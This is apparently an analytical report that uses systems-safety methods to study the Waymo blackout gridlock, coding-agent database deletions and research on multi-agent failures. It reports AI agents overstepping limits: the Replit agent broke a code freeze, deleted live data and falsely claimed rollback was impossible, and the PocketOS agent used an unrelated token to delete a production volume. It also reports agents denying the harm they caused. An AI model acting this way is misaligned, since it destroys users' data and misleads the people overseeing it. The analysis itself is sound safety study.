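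### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) suits this case because it treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, uses *control actions* to keep a process within safe limits. It uses *feedback* to build a *process model*, a representation of the process's state. If the process model is wrong or a control action comes too late, an accident can happen even though no component has failed.

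Leveson and Thomas turned the theory into a method for finding hazards, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and list the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops.
3. Look for control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In San Francisco, one loss to prevent was someone dying because an ambulance arrived late. The hazard was a driverless car that blocked the way and could not move. The control loops might look like this.

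| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | Stop, wait or cross | Sensors, and answers from remote assistants |
| Remote assistants | Cars that request help | Confirm that a car may cross, or give other advice | Requests from the cars |
| Fleet managers | The fleet and the remote assistants | Assign staff, call cars back, suspend the service | Number of requests, news of the outage |
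| City emergency services | Waymo's fleet, through its managers | Ask Waymo to move a car or clear an area | Reports from crews, and Waymo's replies |

STPA recognises four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to a car at a dark signal.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Did it happen on 20 December? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A car's request gets no answer | Possibly, since people had to retrieve some cars |
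| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | An assistant tells a car to cross while a pedestrian is in the way | Not in the published accounts |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An assistant's answer takes several minutes | Yes |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A car goes on waiting in the path of an emergency vehicle | Probably, since at least three cars hindered emergency services |

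Waymo introduced the confirmation check to stop cars from crossing at a dangerous moment. When requests came in faster than answers went out, the check caused late answers and long waits.

The fleet managers also suspended the service late, almost an hour after the surge began. The hearing revealed several reasons. PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, so the managers expected a shorter outage. Waymo's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips immediately. The company also seems to have had no automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, since it reported adding one afterwards.

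The city could have supplied the missing feedback, but its staff were on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline. The hotline slowed when the city needed it, so like the inattentive operator in Uber's test car, it was not an independent backup.

Suspending the service could not clear the streets immediately, because cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark signals, and each crossing could produce another request. Waymo therefore told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves.

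### STPA and machine learning

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three kinds of machine-learning system. One warns doctors in the Netherlands of possible sepsis in premature babies, another in Canada learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and the third generates images that artists use for storyboards. STPA's four steps could be applied to all three, although the researchers had to widen the list of losses to include, for example, privacy and creativity.

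They found that testing a component alone could miss a serious hazard. For example, the sepsis program might be accurate enough, but a doctor who trusted it too much or misread an alarm could still make a fatal misdiagnosis.

The study also found that a component can change roles. The sepsis program normally advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow the program's alarms, the program controls what they do. Waymo's remote assistants are in a similar position. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". But if a car cannot leave until they answer, their answer is a control action.

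Rismani and colleagues extend STPA to cover losses that arise when a system's abilities or uses outgrow its safeguards, which traditional STPA does not usually consider. This happened at Waymo, which had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was still using them with a much larger fleet. The study does not measure how many accidents STPA would prevent. The researchers compared the hazards they found with the literature and consulted experts, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions.

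Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They found that a valid command to stop the agent could arrive too late to prevent harm if the company took too long to decide or a warning was delayed in a queue, even if no component failed. They worked from public documents about a generic company and have not confirmed that the hazard occurs in practice. Waymo's late confirmations are a real example of the same pattern.

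### Three labels for one event

In its blog post, Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. This plausibly explains the traffic as a whole, since police had to direct cars by hand. It explains less well why Waymo's own cars stalled, because the company had designed them to handle dark signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, who said the outage was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

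Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others. A car that has received its answer still can't move if the car in front is waiting, so staff may have to release particular cars first. Smith suggests that this is difficult when a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

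The same weakness helps explain the backlog. When staff are idle, one more request causes almost no delay, but in a backlog it delays every request behind it. A car that considers only its own intersection will therefore request help too often in a blackout.

| Label | What it blames | Verdict it suggests | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure | PG&E's substation | Component failure | A more reliable power supply |
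| Operational management failure | Waymo's staffing and its late suspension | Component failure, if Waymo had to meet a standard for either | More staff and earlier suspension |
| Cars treated as independent | The combined effect of many cars following one rule | Component interaction | Coordination across the fleet |

### Whether anyone had to answer in time

Koopman's label fits the three-question test only if somebody had required Waymo to meet a certain capacity or response time. No such requirement appears in the published accounts. At the March hearing, company representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and that their network delays varied. This suggests that each company was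 deciding for itself how much delay was safe.

California's rule for the hotline took effect after the blackout. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026. The overview mentions no time limit for responding to a car's request for help and no minimum number of remote assistants.

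Waymo opposes a similar rule for calls from passengers. It told the commission that a required response time would limit its flexibility, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more situations alone. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed ratio of staff to cars, since demand can be so different in a blackout than on an ordinary day, but a weaker objection to a rule that specifies only the result. For example, a regulator could require that no car wait in an intersection for more than two minutes, even if a third of the city's signals are dark. Waymo could comply by adding staff, reducing the number of requests or putting fewer cars on the road.

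If PG&E's substation is on the list of parts, the event was a mixed case. The substation failed, but the cars blocked the streets because Waymo had designed them to wait for staff to answer their requests, and there were too many requests to answer promptly. PG&E could have changed the substation independently of Waymo, which is a good reason to list it.

If we analyze only Waymo's service and treat the blackout as a condition it had to handle, it is unclear whether this was a component failure accident or a component interaction accident. The cars followed their rule, and nothing suggests that individual remote assistants neglected their work. If Waymo had an internal requirement to answer within a minute during a large outage, its remote operation failed, making this a component failure accident. If Waymo had explicitly planned only for smaller outages, the blocked streets were a component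 interaction accident.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that in a regional outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, halving the requests would bring them down to 15 a minute, and the backlog would disappear without extra staff. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

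The repair removes a safety check when intersections are unusually disorderly. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and said letting the cars drive without the check could have resolved the jams. That may well be the better choice, but outsiders can't judge how much protection the check gave. None of the companies that answered the senator disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

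The repair also leaves open where a car should wait if it still needs help. When a driving system cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) reviews incidents in which stopped cars blocked traffic or emergency services, including one in 2023 when about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach. It concludes that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but does not guarantee safety for everyone else on the road.

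Waymo's cars have blocked streets in San Francisco again, though the published accounts do not describe another backlog at dark signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of cars, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that stuck cars caused traffic jams again on 18 November, when a storm flooded several streets. This time the company had acted earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) notes that Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 am.

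California's new rules also give the city a stronger control action, though it will help only if the cars can move. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and that companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and say whether several of their cars were involved at once, which should make fleet-wide problems easier to see. But a car counts as immobilized only if it is in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96 percent of the long stops on 20 December ended with the car driving on by itself, so those stops would not have counted.

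## Coding agents that deleted live systems

Some coding agents have done damage by acting without a person's approval, whereas Waymo's cars blocked streets because they waited for it. A *coding agent* is a program in which a language model chooses commands, runs them on a computer and uses the results to choose the next ones. Its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it can use) determine what it can destroy, but instructions in its prompt usually define what it should leave alone.

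### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app there. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's *production database*, the live data that users depend on, including 1,206 records of executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

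The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin got the data back. The false statement could have made a temporary loss permanent, although it didn't cause the deletion.

Lemkin had not realised that the app used the same database for development and live data. Joe Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing one database had made changes simpler. Except for the freeze, the requirements below are inferred from how the platform worked.

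| Part | What it had to do | What it did | Verdict on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Change nothing during the freeze without permission | Chose commands that deleted live data | Failed |
| Agent software | Run the commands the model chose | Ran them | Met its requirements |
| Credentials | Give the agent access to the app's database | Gave it access | Met their requirements |
| Database | Carry out commands that came with valid credentials | Deleted the records | Met its requirements |
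| User | No known duty to separate the live data | Relied on instructions | No known failure |
| Approval step | None that could enforce the freeze | – | Absent |

This was a mixed case by the three-question test. The model disobeyed, but if development had used a separate database, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. On Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, the wrong command alone was enough to cause the loss.

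In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the role of the shared database. They built an offline copy of such an app, declared a code freeze and asked agents to repair a broken search. The app's tests recreated a table in the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its repair erased 1,206 records. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, in which the tests used a temporary database.

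The choice of model also mattered, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 further sessions. The experiment is better evidence about the database than about Replit's agent, because running a test is a more innocent mistake than the one SaaStr describes, where the agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned no results.

### Why a prompt is a weak requirement

An agent that ignores a code freeze in its prompt has failed to meet a requirement. But the database never receives the prompt and checks only the agent's credentials. That check relies on the unwritten assumption that anyone who has the credentials is entitled to use them.

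The prompt therefore forbids actions that the credentials allow. An agent can follow the prompt by never using that access, but only the credentials limit the damage if the agent goes wrong, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule each time it runs a command. Over 10,000 commands, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the agent's credentials don't permit the forbidden action, it can't carry out that action unless it finds other credentials.

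Repeating the rule does not help much. Wang and colleagues took simulated incidents that a model usually got wrong and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the five models they tested caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of sessions. With the rule restated in the user's message, they still caused harm in 67 to 80 percent. Adding a note after each command's output to name the danger and its consequence worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 session in 40, although some other models still did so in up to 62 percent of sessions.

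This suggests that agents often don't connect the rule with the command they are about to run. An agent told to "change nothing" may still run a test, because tests normally change nothing that matters. In the 164 harmful sessions whose transcripts the researchers checked, the agent never mentioned the danger beforehand.

An agent can also lose an instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an assistant that deleted a Meta safety director's emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. She believes it lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space.

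Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, distinguish an agent's *mandate*, which is what its task and the organisation's policies authorise, from its *effective authority*, which is everything its tools and credentials let it cause. They work for a security company, which has an interest in finding gaps between the two. In their main example, three developers had switched off approvals because the constant questions interrupted their work, and two of their agents then deleted tables from production systems. Nobody lost anything, because both were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table in the same way.

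### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

An agent can do damage without breaking an explicit rule. Wang and colleagues found 72 reported incidents in which agents had caused real harm, and rule-breaking was the main cause in only 7. In 23, the main cause was that the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. In 21, it was that the agent took a drastic step that a human process would have checked first. They recorded only one cause per incident, so some of the other 65 may also have involved rule-breaking.

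A disputed outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) may belong in the last group. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that a service for examining cloud costs had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

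Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries, and that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

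Amazon's critics, mostly employees speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though they normally would. One senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Employees also said that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

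These accounts are compatible with three different verdicts.

- If the role was wider than Amazon's rules allowed and Kiro stayed within its task, this was a mixed case.
- If Kiro also exceeded its task, both the role and the agent failed, which makes it a component failure accident.
- If the role was as wide as Amazon intended and Kiro stayed within its task, it was a component interaction accident.

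Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Kiro's deletion was a component failure accident or a component interaction accident. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published its internal report, and the public accounts give neither Kiro's instructions nor the approval settings. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the deletion, and they think this is because the public reports leave out what led up to it.

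### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, gives the following sequence of events.

1. An agent in Cursor, a code editor, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in *staging*, a test copy of the system.
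2. It met a credential that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database.
3. It found a token for Railway, the hosting company, in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion command. The volume held the production database, and nine seconds later the data and its backups were gone.

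Crane wrote this while the data still seemed lost. Railway later recovered it, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

| Part | What it had to do | What it did | Verdict on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Never guess, and run no destructive git commands unless asked | Guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Failed, if the rule against guessing counts |
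| Agent software | Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails "can stop" destructive actions | Let the command through | Undetermined |
| Token | Give access to everything in the account | Gave it | Met its requirements |
| Railway's interface | Carry out any authenticated command at once | Deleted the volume | Met its requirements |
| User | No agreed duty to use a narrower token | Kept a powerful token where the agent could find it | Undetermined |
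| Approval step | None for commands sent this way | – | Absent |

It is less clear here than in the Replit case that the agent disobeyed. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the git rule did not literally apply. The rule against guessing is vague, because a language model has to infer something at almost every step. But the agent did something irreversible without checking a fact it could have looked up, which breaks that rule on any sensible reading. This is therefore also a mixed case, though someone who thinks the rule against guessing is too vague to count would call it a component interaction accident.

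The agent later wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This statement is weak evidence, although Crane presents it as a confession. Wang and colleagues disregard agents' explanations of their own actions because agents often misreport what they did. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. The statement is useful mainly because it quotes the rules, which Crane says match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own.

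Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains.

### Who each label blames

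| Label | Party it blames | Repair it suggests | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| User error | Whoever set the permissions or supervised the agent | Training and narrower permissions | Component failure |
| AI error | Whoever made the model or the agent | Better training or clearer instructions | Component failure |
| Missing barrier | Whoever runs the platform or the live system | Separate databases, delayed deletion or a second approval | Component interaction |

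Amazon itself made Kiro, ran the service and employed the engineer. Calling the interruption "user error" blames the engineer and protects a product that Amazon sells to others, although Amazon also controlled the permissions and the approval rules. Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the interruption shows that the role was dangerous, but not that a person repairing the same fault would have deleted the whole environment.

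Replit's chief executive, Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. He thereby accepted that Replit had left out a barrier, when he could have said that Lemkin should have known about the shared database. At PocketOS, three companies could share the blame. Crane criticises Cursor and Railway at length but treats the stored token as Railway's fault for not warning him. Abdelwahab attributes the deletion to the agent's interpretation of its task, but concedes that Railway's token page and deletion command needed work.

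People can also blame AI too readily. Wang and colleagues mention a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

How an accident is classified may also affect who pays for it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers could investigate such losses, compares the Replit and PocketOS incidents and finds the same weakness in both, a poorly enforced boundary between development and production. In the Replit case, it considers the decisive issue to be that the agent could reach live data despite its instructions, and it recommends relying on logs and database records rather than the agent's account.

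### What the companies changed

Replit's main repair was to separate the databases. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. This separation removes the interaction that made the deletion so damaging, but it does not make the agent more likely to follow instructions. After the first repairs, SaaStr complained that a code freeze was still impossible to enforce, although Replit was adding a planning-only mode.

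The separation between the development and live databases is also incomplete, because publishing the app applies changes in the development database's structure to the live one. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can remove it from the live data too. Replit warns about such changes and applies them only after the user approves, so the last safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

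Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, but announced no change to Kiro. The training fits Amazon's diagnosis of user error, but peer review better fits a diagnosis of a missing barrier, since it protects the system from mistakes by both engineers and agents.

Some evidence suggests that requiring approval can prevent harm. When Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But this user approved only what the task called for and never got tired, unlike the developers in Salomon and colleagues' example, who switched their approvals off. Confirmation also lowered GPT-5.6-luna's task completion rate to 26 percent, from 40 percent without any defence.

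Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them through its website, and it now does the same for commands sent by programs. It also delays the deletion of backups. Someone who notices within two days can undo the damage, whether the agent disobeyed, the token was too powerful or the customer was careless. Railway has been slower to deal with the token, promising only to review how customers choose one.

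## Studies of how teams of language-model agents fail

The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS each worked alone. Developers also build *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents divide a task and send one another messages. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with one agent acting as chief executive and others as programmers and testers. Each agent in a multi-agent system normally runs on a general-purpose language model and differs from the others mainly in its instructions.

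Teams of language-model agents seem well suited to counting accidents of each type, because their parts are easy to list, their messages are recorded, and researchers can run the same task many times. The losses are mild, usually a wrong answer or a program that doesn't work, but the same three questions apply to them.

### Fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. Six experts helped read the records of runs and listed the problems they saw, instead of starting with a fixed list. They labelled runs independently, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

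The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two people agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The experts reached a kappa of 0.88. If they would have agreed 80 percent of the time by chance, this kappa means they agreed 97.6 percent of the time. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

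The table shows each mode's share of all the labels. The last column, which is not part of MAST, shows the result of the three-question test with each agent treated as a component.

| Group | Mode | Share | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Component failure if the specification was clear |
| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Component failure if the role was clear |
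| System design | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Depends on whether it had to avoid repetition |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Component failure |
| System design | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Component failure if it had a stopping rule |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Component failure |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Depends on whether it had to ask |
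| Inter-agent misalignment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Component failure |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholds information | 0.85% | Depends on whether it had to share it |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Depends on whether it had to use it |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Component failure |
| Task verification | Ends the task too early | 6.2% | Component failure if it had a stopping rule |
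| Task verification | Checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Depends on whether any agent had to check it |
| Task verification | Checks the result wrongly | 9.1% | Component failure |

System design accounts for 44.2 percent of the labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32.35 percent and verification for 23.5 percent. One run can have several labels, so these are not shares of failed runs.

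The grouping has changed. An early workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups, one of them called "specification ambiguities and misalignment". A later version called its first group "specification issues", and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites that version's figures. The older names suggested that the instructions were at fault, although two modes in the present group are about agents not following their instructions.

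### Why the groups do not match the accident types

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links the three groups to the specifications given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for checking their joint work. Most of the failure modes in the handoff group need only one agent, so that group's share of about 32 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of interaction accidents.

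Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent worked alone, using tools, but it still failed to ask for clarification, drifted away from its task and acted against its own reasoning. With the model Kimi-K2, it acted against its own reasoning in 92 percent of failed runs. These three failure modes account for 27.4 of the 32.35 percentage points in MAST's inter-agent group.

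Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input do need at least two agents, but they make up only 2.75 percent of the labels, and even these are not always interaction accidents. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, one agent knew what kind of username a phone app required but didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong kind and never asked. If the first agent's instructions required it to pass on such details, that agent failed. If neither agent had instructions about this, both could have followed their instructions and the login would still have failed.

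Agents sometimes also have a duty to withhold information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information, and finds that the same act can be faithful to one person and a failure for another. For instance, an agent negotiating for a buyer should not tell the seller's agent the highest price the buyer would pay.

Disobeying the task specification is the hardest failure mode to classify, because the label implies that the specification was good enough to obey. Cemri and colleagues list a poor division of roles and work, a poor request from the user, and the limits of the language model as possible causes. Only the last is clearly a failure of the agent. When they asked ChatDev for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. The request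 did not rule out a fixed list, so the case is undetermined by the three-question test. They then explicitly asked for a program without a fixed list, and ChatDev failed by using one again.

The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. An agent that follows such a plan has met its requirements, and MAST has no failure mode for obeying a bad instruction.

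Adding up the table's last column gives 34.7 percent component failures. The other 65 percent or so could be component failures, interaction failures or undetermined cases, depending on what each agent was required to do. MAST therefore can't show which accident type is more common, even among the runs it covers.

Cemri and colleagues also tried two repairs on ChatDev without changing the language model. Clearer roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a new step that checked the program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. These gains show that the design of the team matters, but not that the original failures came from interactions between agents, because a checking step can catch one agent's mistake just as well as a misunderstanding between two.

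*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives clearer examples of interaction, from teams of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. An agent that gives weight to its critics may be doing what its designers asked. In another, a team seeking consensus drifted towards a midpoint, a failure that did not fit any single MAST mode.

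### The search for one culprit

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the cause of a failure, a task known as *automated failure attribution*. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with defining the task in 2025 and building a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, experts marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

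The definition of a decisive error works like this:

1. Take a failed run and replace one agent's action at one step with a correct action.
2. Let the run continue from there.
3. If the team now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error.
4. If several actions qualify, choose the earliest.

Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ₍ₜ₎ be the same run with step *t* corrected. The step at fault is the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible for the failure. In practice, the experts judged from the transcript whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed.

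The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested named the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs and the right step in 14.2 percent.

The definition suits component failures much better than interaction failures. If one agent misreads a table and the others use its wrong number, correcting the misreading makes the run succeed. In an interaction failure, two agents might have instructions that don't mention units. A research agent reports the distance between two towns as "50", meaning miles, and a planning agent takes the figure as kilometres and orders too little fuel.

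The run would have succeeded if the research agent had included the unit in its first message, or if the planning agent had asked about it. Both omissions qualify as decisive errors, and the rule assigns blame to the research agent because it acted first. If the planning agent had instead started the exchange by asking "How far is it?", specifying kilometres in that question would also have saved the run. The blame would then move to the planning agent, even though its duties are the same in both versions. The run failed because one agent relied on an assumption that the other had never guaranteed, as at Cloudflare, but the rule assigns blame according to who spoke first.

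The rule has the opposite problem when two errors are each enough to ruin the result, because no single step then meets the definition. If one agent gets the costs wrong and another gets the dates wrong, correcting only one error still leaves a bad report.

### Newer benchmarks and their scores

Later benchmarks have better evidence for each label, but most still attribute each failure to a single cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it includes only runs in which the inserted error changed the outcome from success to failure. This is much better evidence that the error caused the failure than an expert's guess about what would have happened without it.

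Each error in the benchmark is inserted at a particular step taken by a particular agent, so every run has exactly one agent at fault. This is true even of the coordination errors among the benchmark's 18 kinds of error. This method can't produce a run in which all the agents followed their instructions and failed together.

Studies attribute a failure to a single agent even when the system is built around discussion. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method on Who&When Pro runs from DyLAN, in which agents debate an answer, and the correct label for these runs is one agent in one round. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how errors spread through a team, but its score still depends on naming one agent and one exact step.

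Language models remain poor at tracing failures as Who&When defines the task. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10 percent accurate. Its own small model, trained to trace failures, beat much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18 percent on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) still found that every model it tested had low accuracy at identifying the step responsible, and that larger or more capable models were not consistently better.

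The benchmark may be partly responsible for these scores, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). For the paper, three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one.

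The disagreement was often about what the agents should have done. In one case, an analyst expected the team to search the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code. They could read the same transcript and blame different steps because nobody had specified the strategy. This is the second of the three questions, and studying the transcript more carefully will not answer it.

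The researchers therefore asked models to rank the suspicious steps and compared each ranking with the experts' combined ranking, using a score that reaches 1 when the two match perfectly. On teams designed by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. On automatically designed teams, which had much shorter runs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combinations of models from different companies scored higher still.

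These results show that a model can name a defensible step as the cause of a failure and still get no credit on Who&When, because the experts chose a different step. The results measure how well models agree with experts, who may also be wrong about the cause when they read a transcript.

### Restarting a run to see where it was lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such judgments by experiment. They restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent from many points, let the agent finish repeatedly, and counted how often it succeeded. They studied a single agent, not a team, but the method does not depend on which agent took each step.

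Let *V*ₜ be the agent's chance of success after step *t*. The loss at that step is

Δₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ − *V*ₜ

A failed run ends with *V* at zero, so the losses over the whole run add up to the chance of success at the start. In one run, the agent was repairing the plotting library matplotlib. At step 6 it ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 attempts to 0 in 32.

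In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for at least half of the loss. Four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the transcripts and tried to name the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The chance of success did not fall at all at 66 percent of the steps they named. A human expert did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers tested.

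The researchers calculated that using the real curve to restart at the best point would raise the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting wherever a language model flagged a mistake would lower it slightly. But measuring one curve took 331 restarts on average, and in simulations that many restarts identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time.

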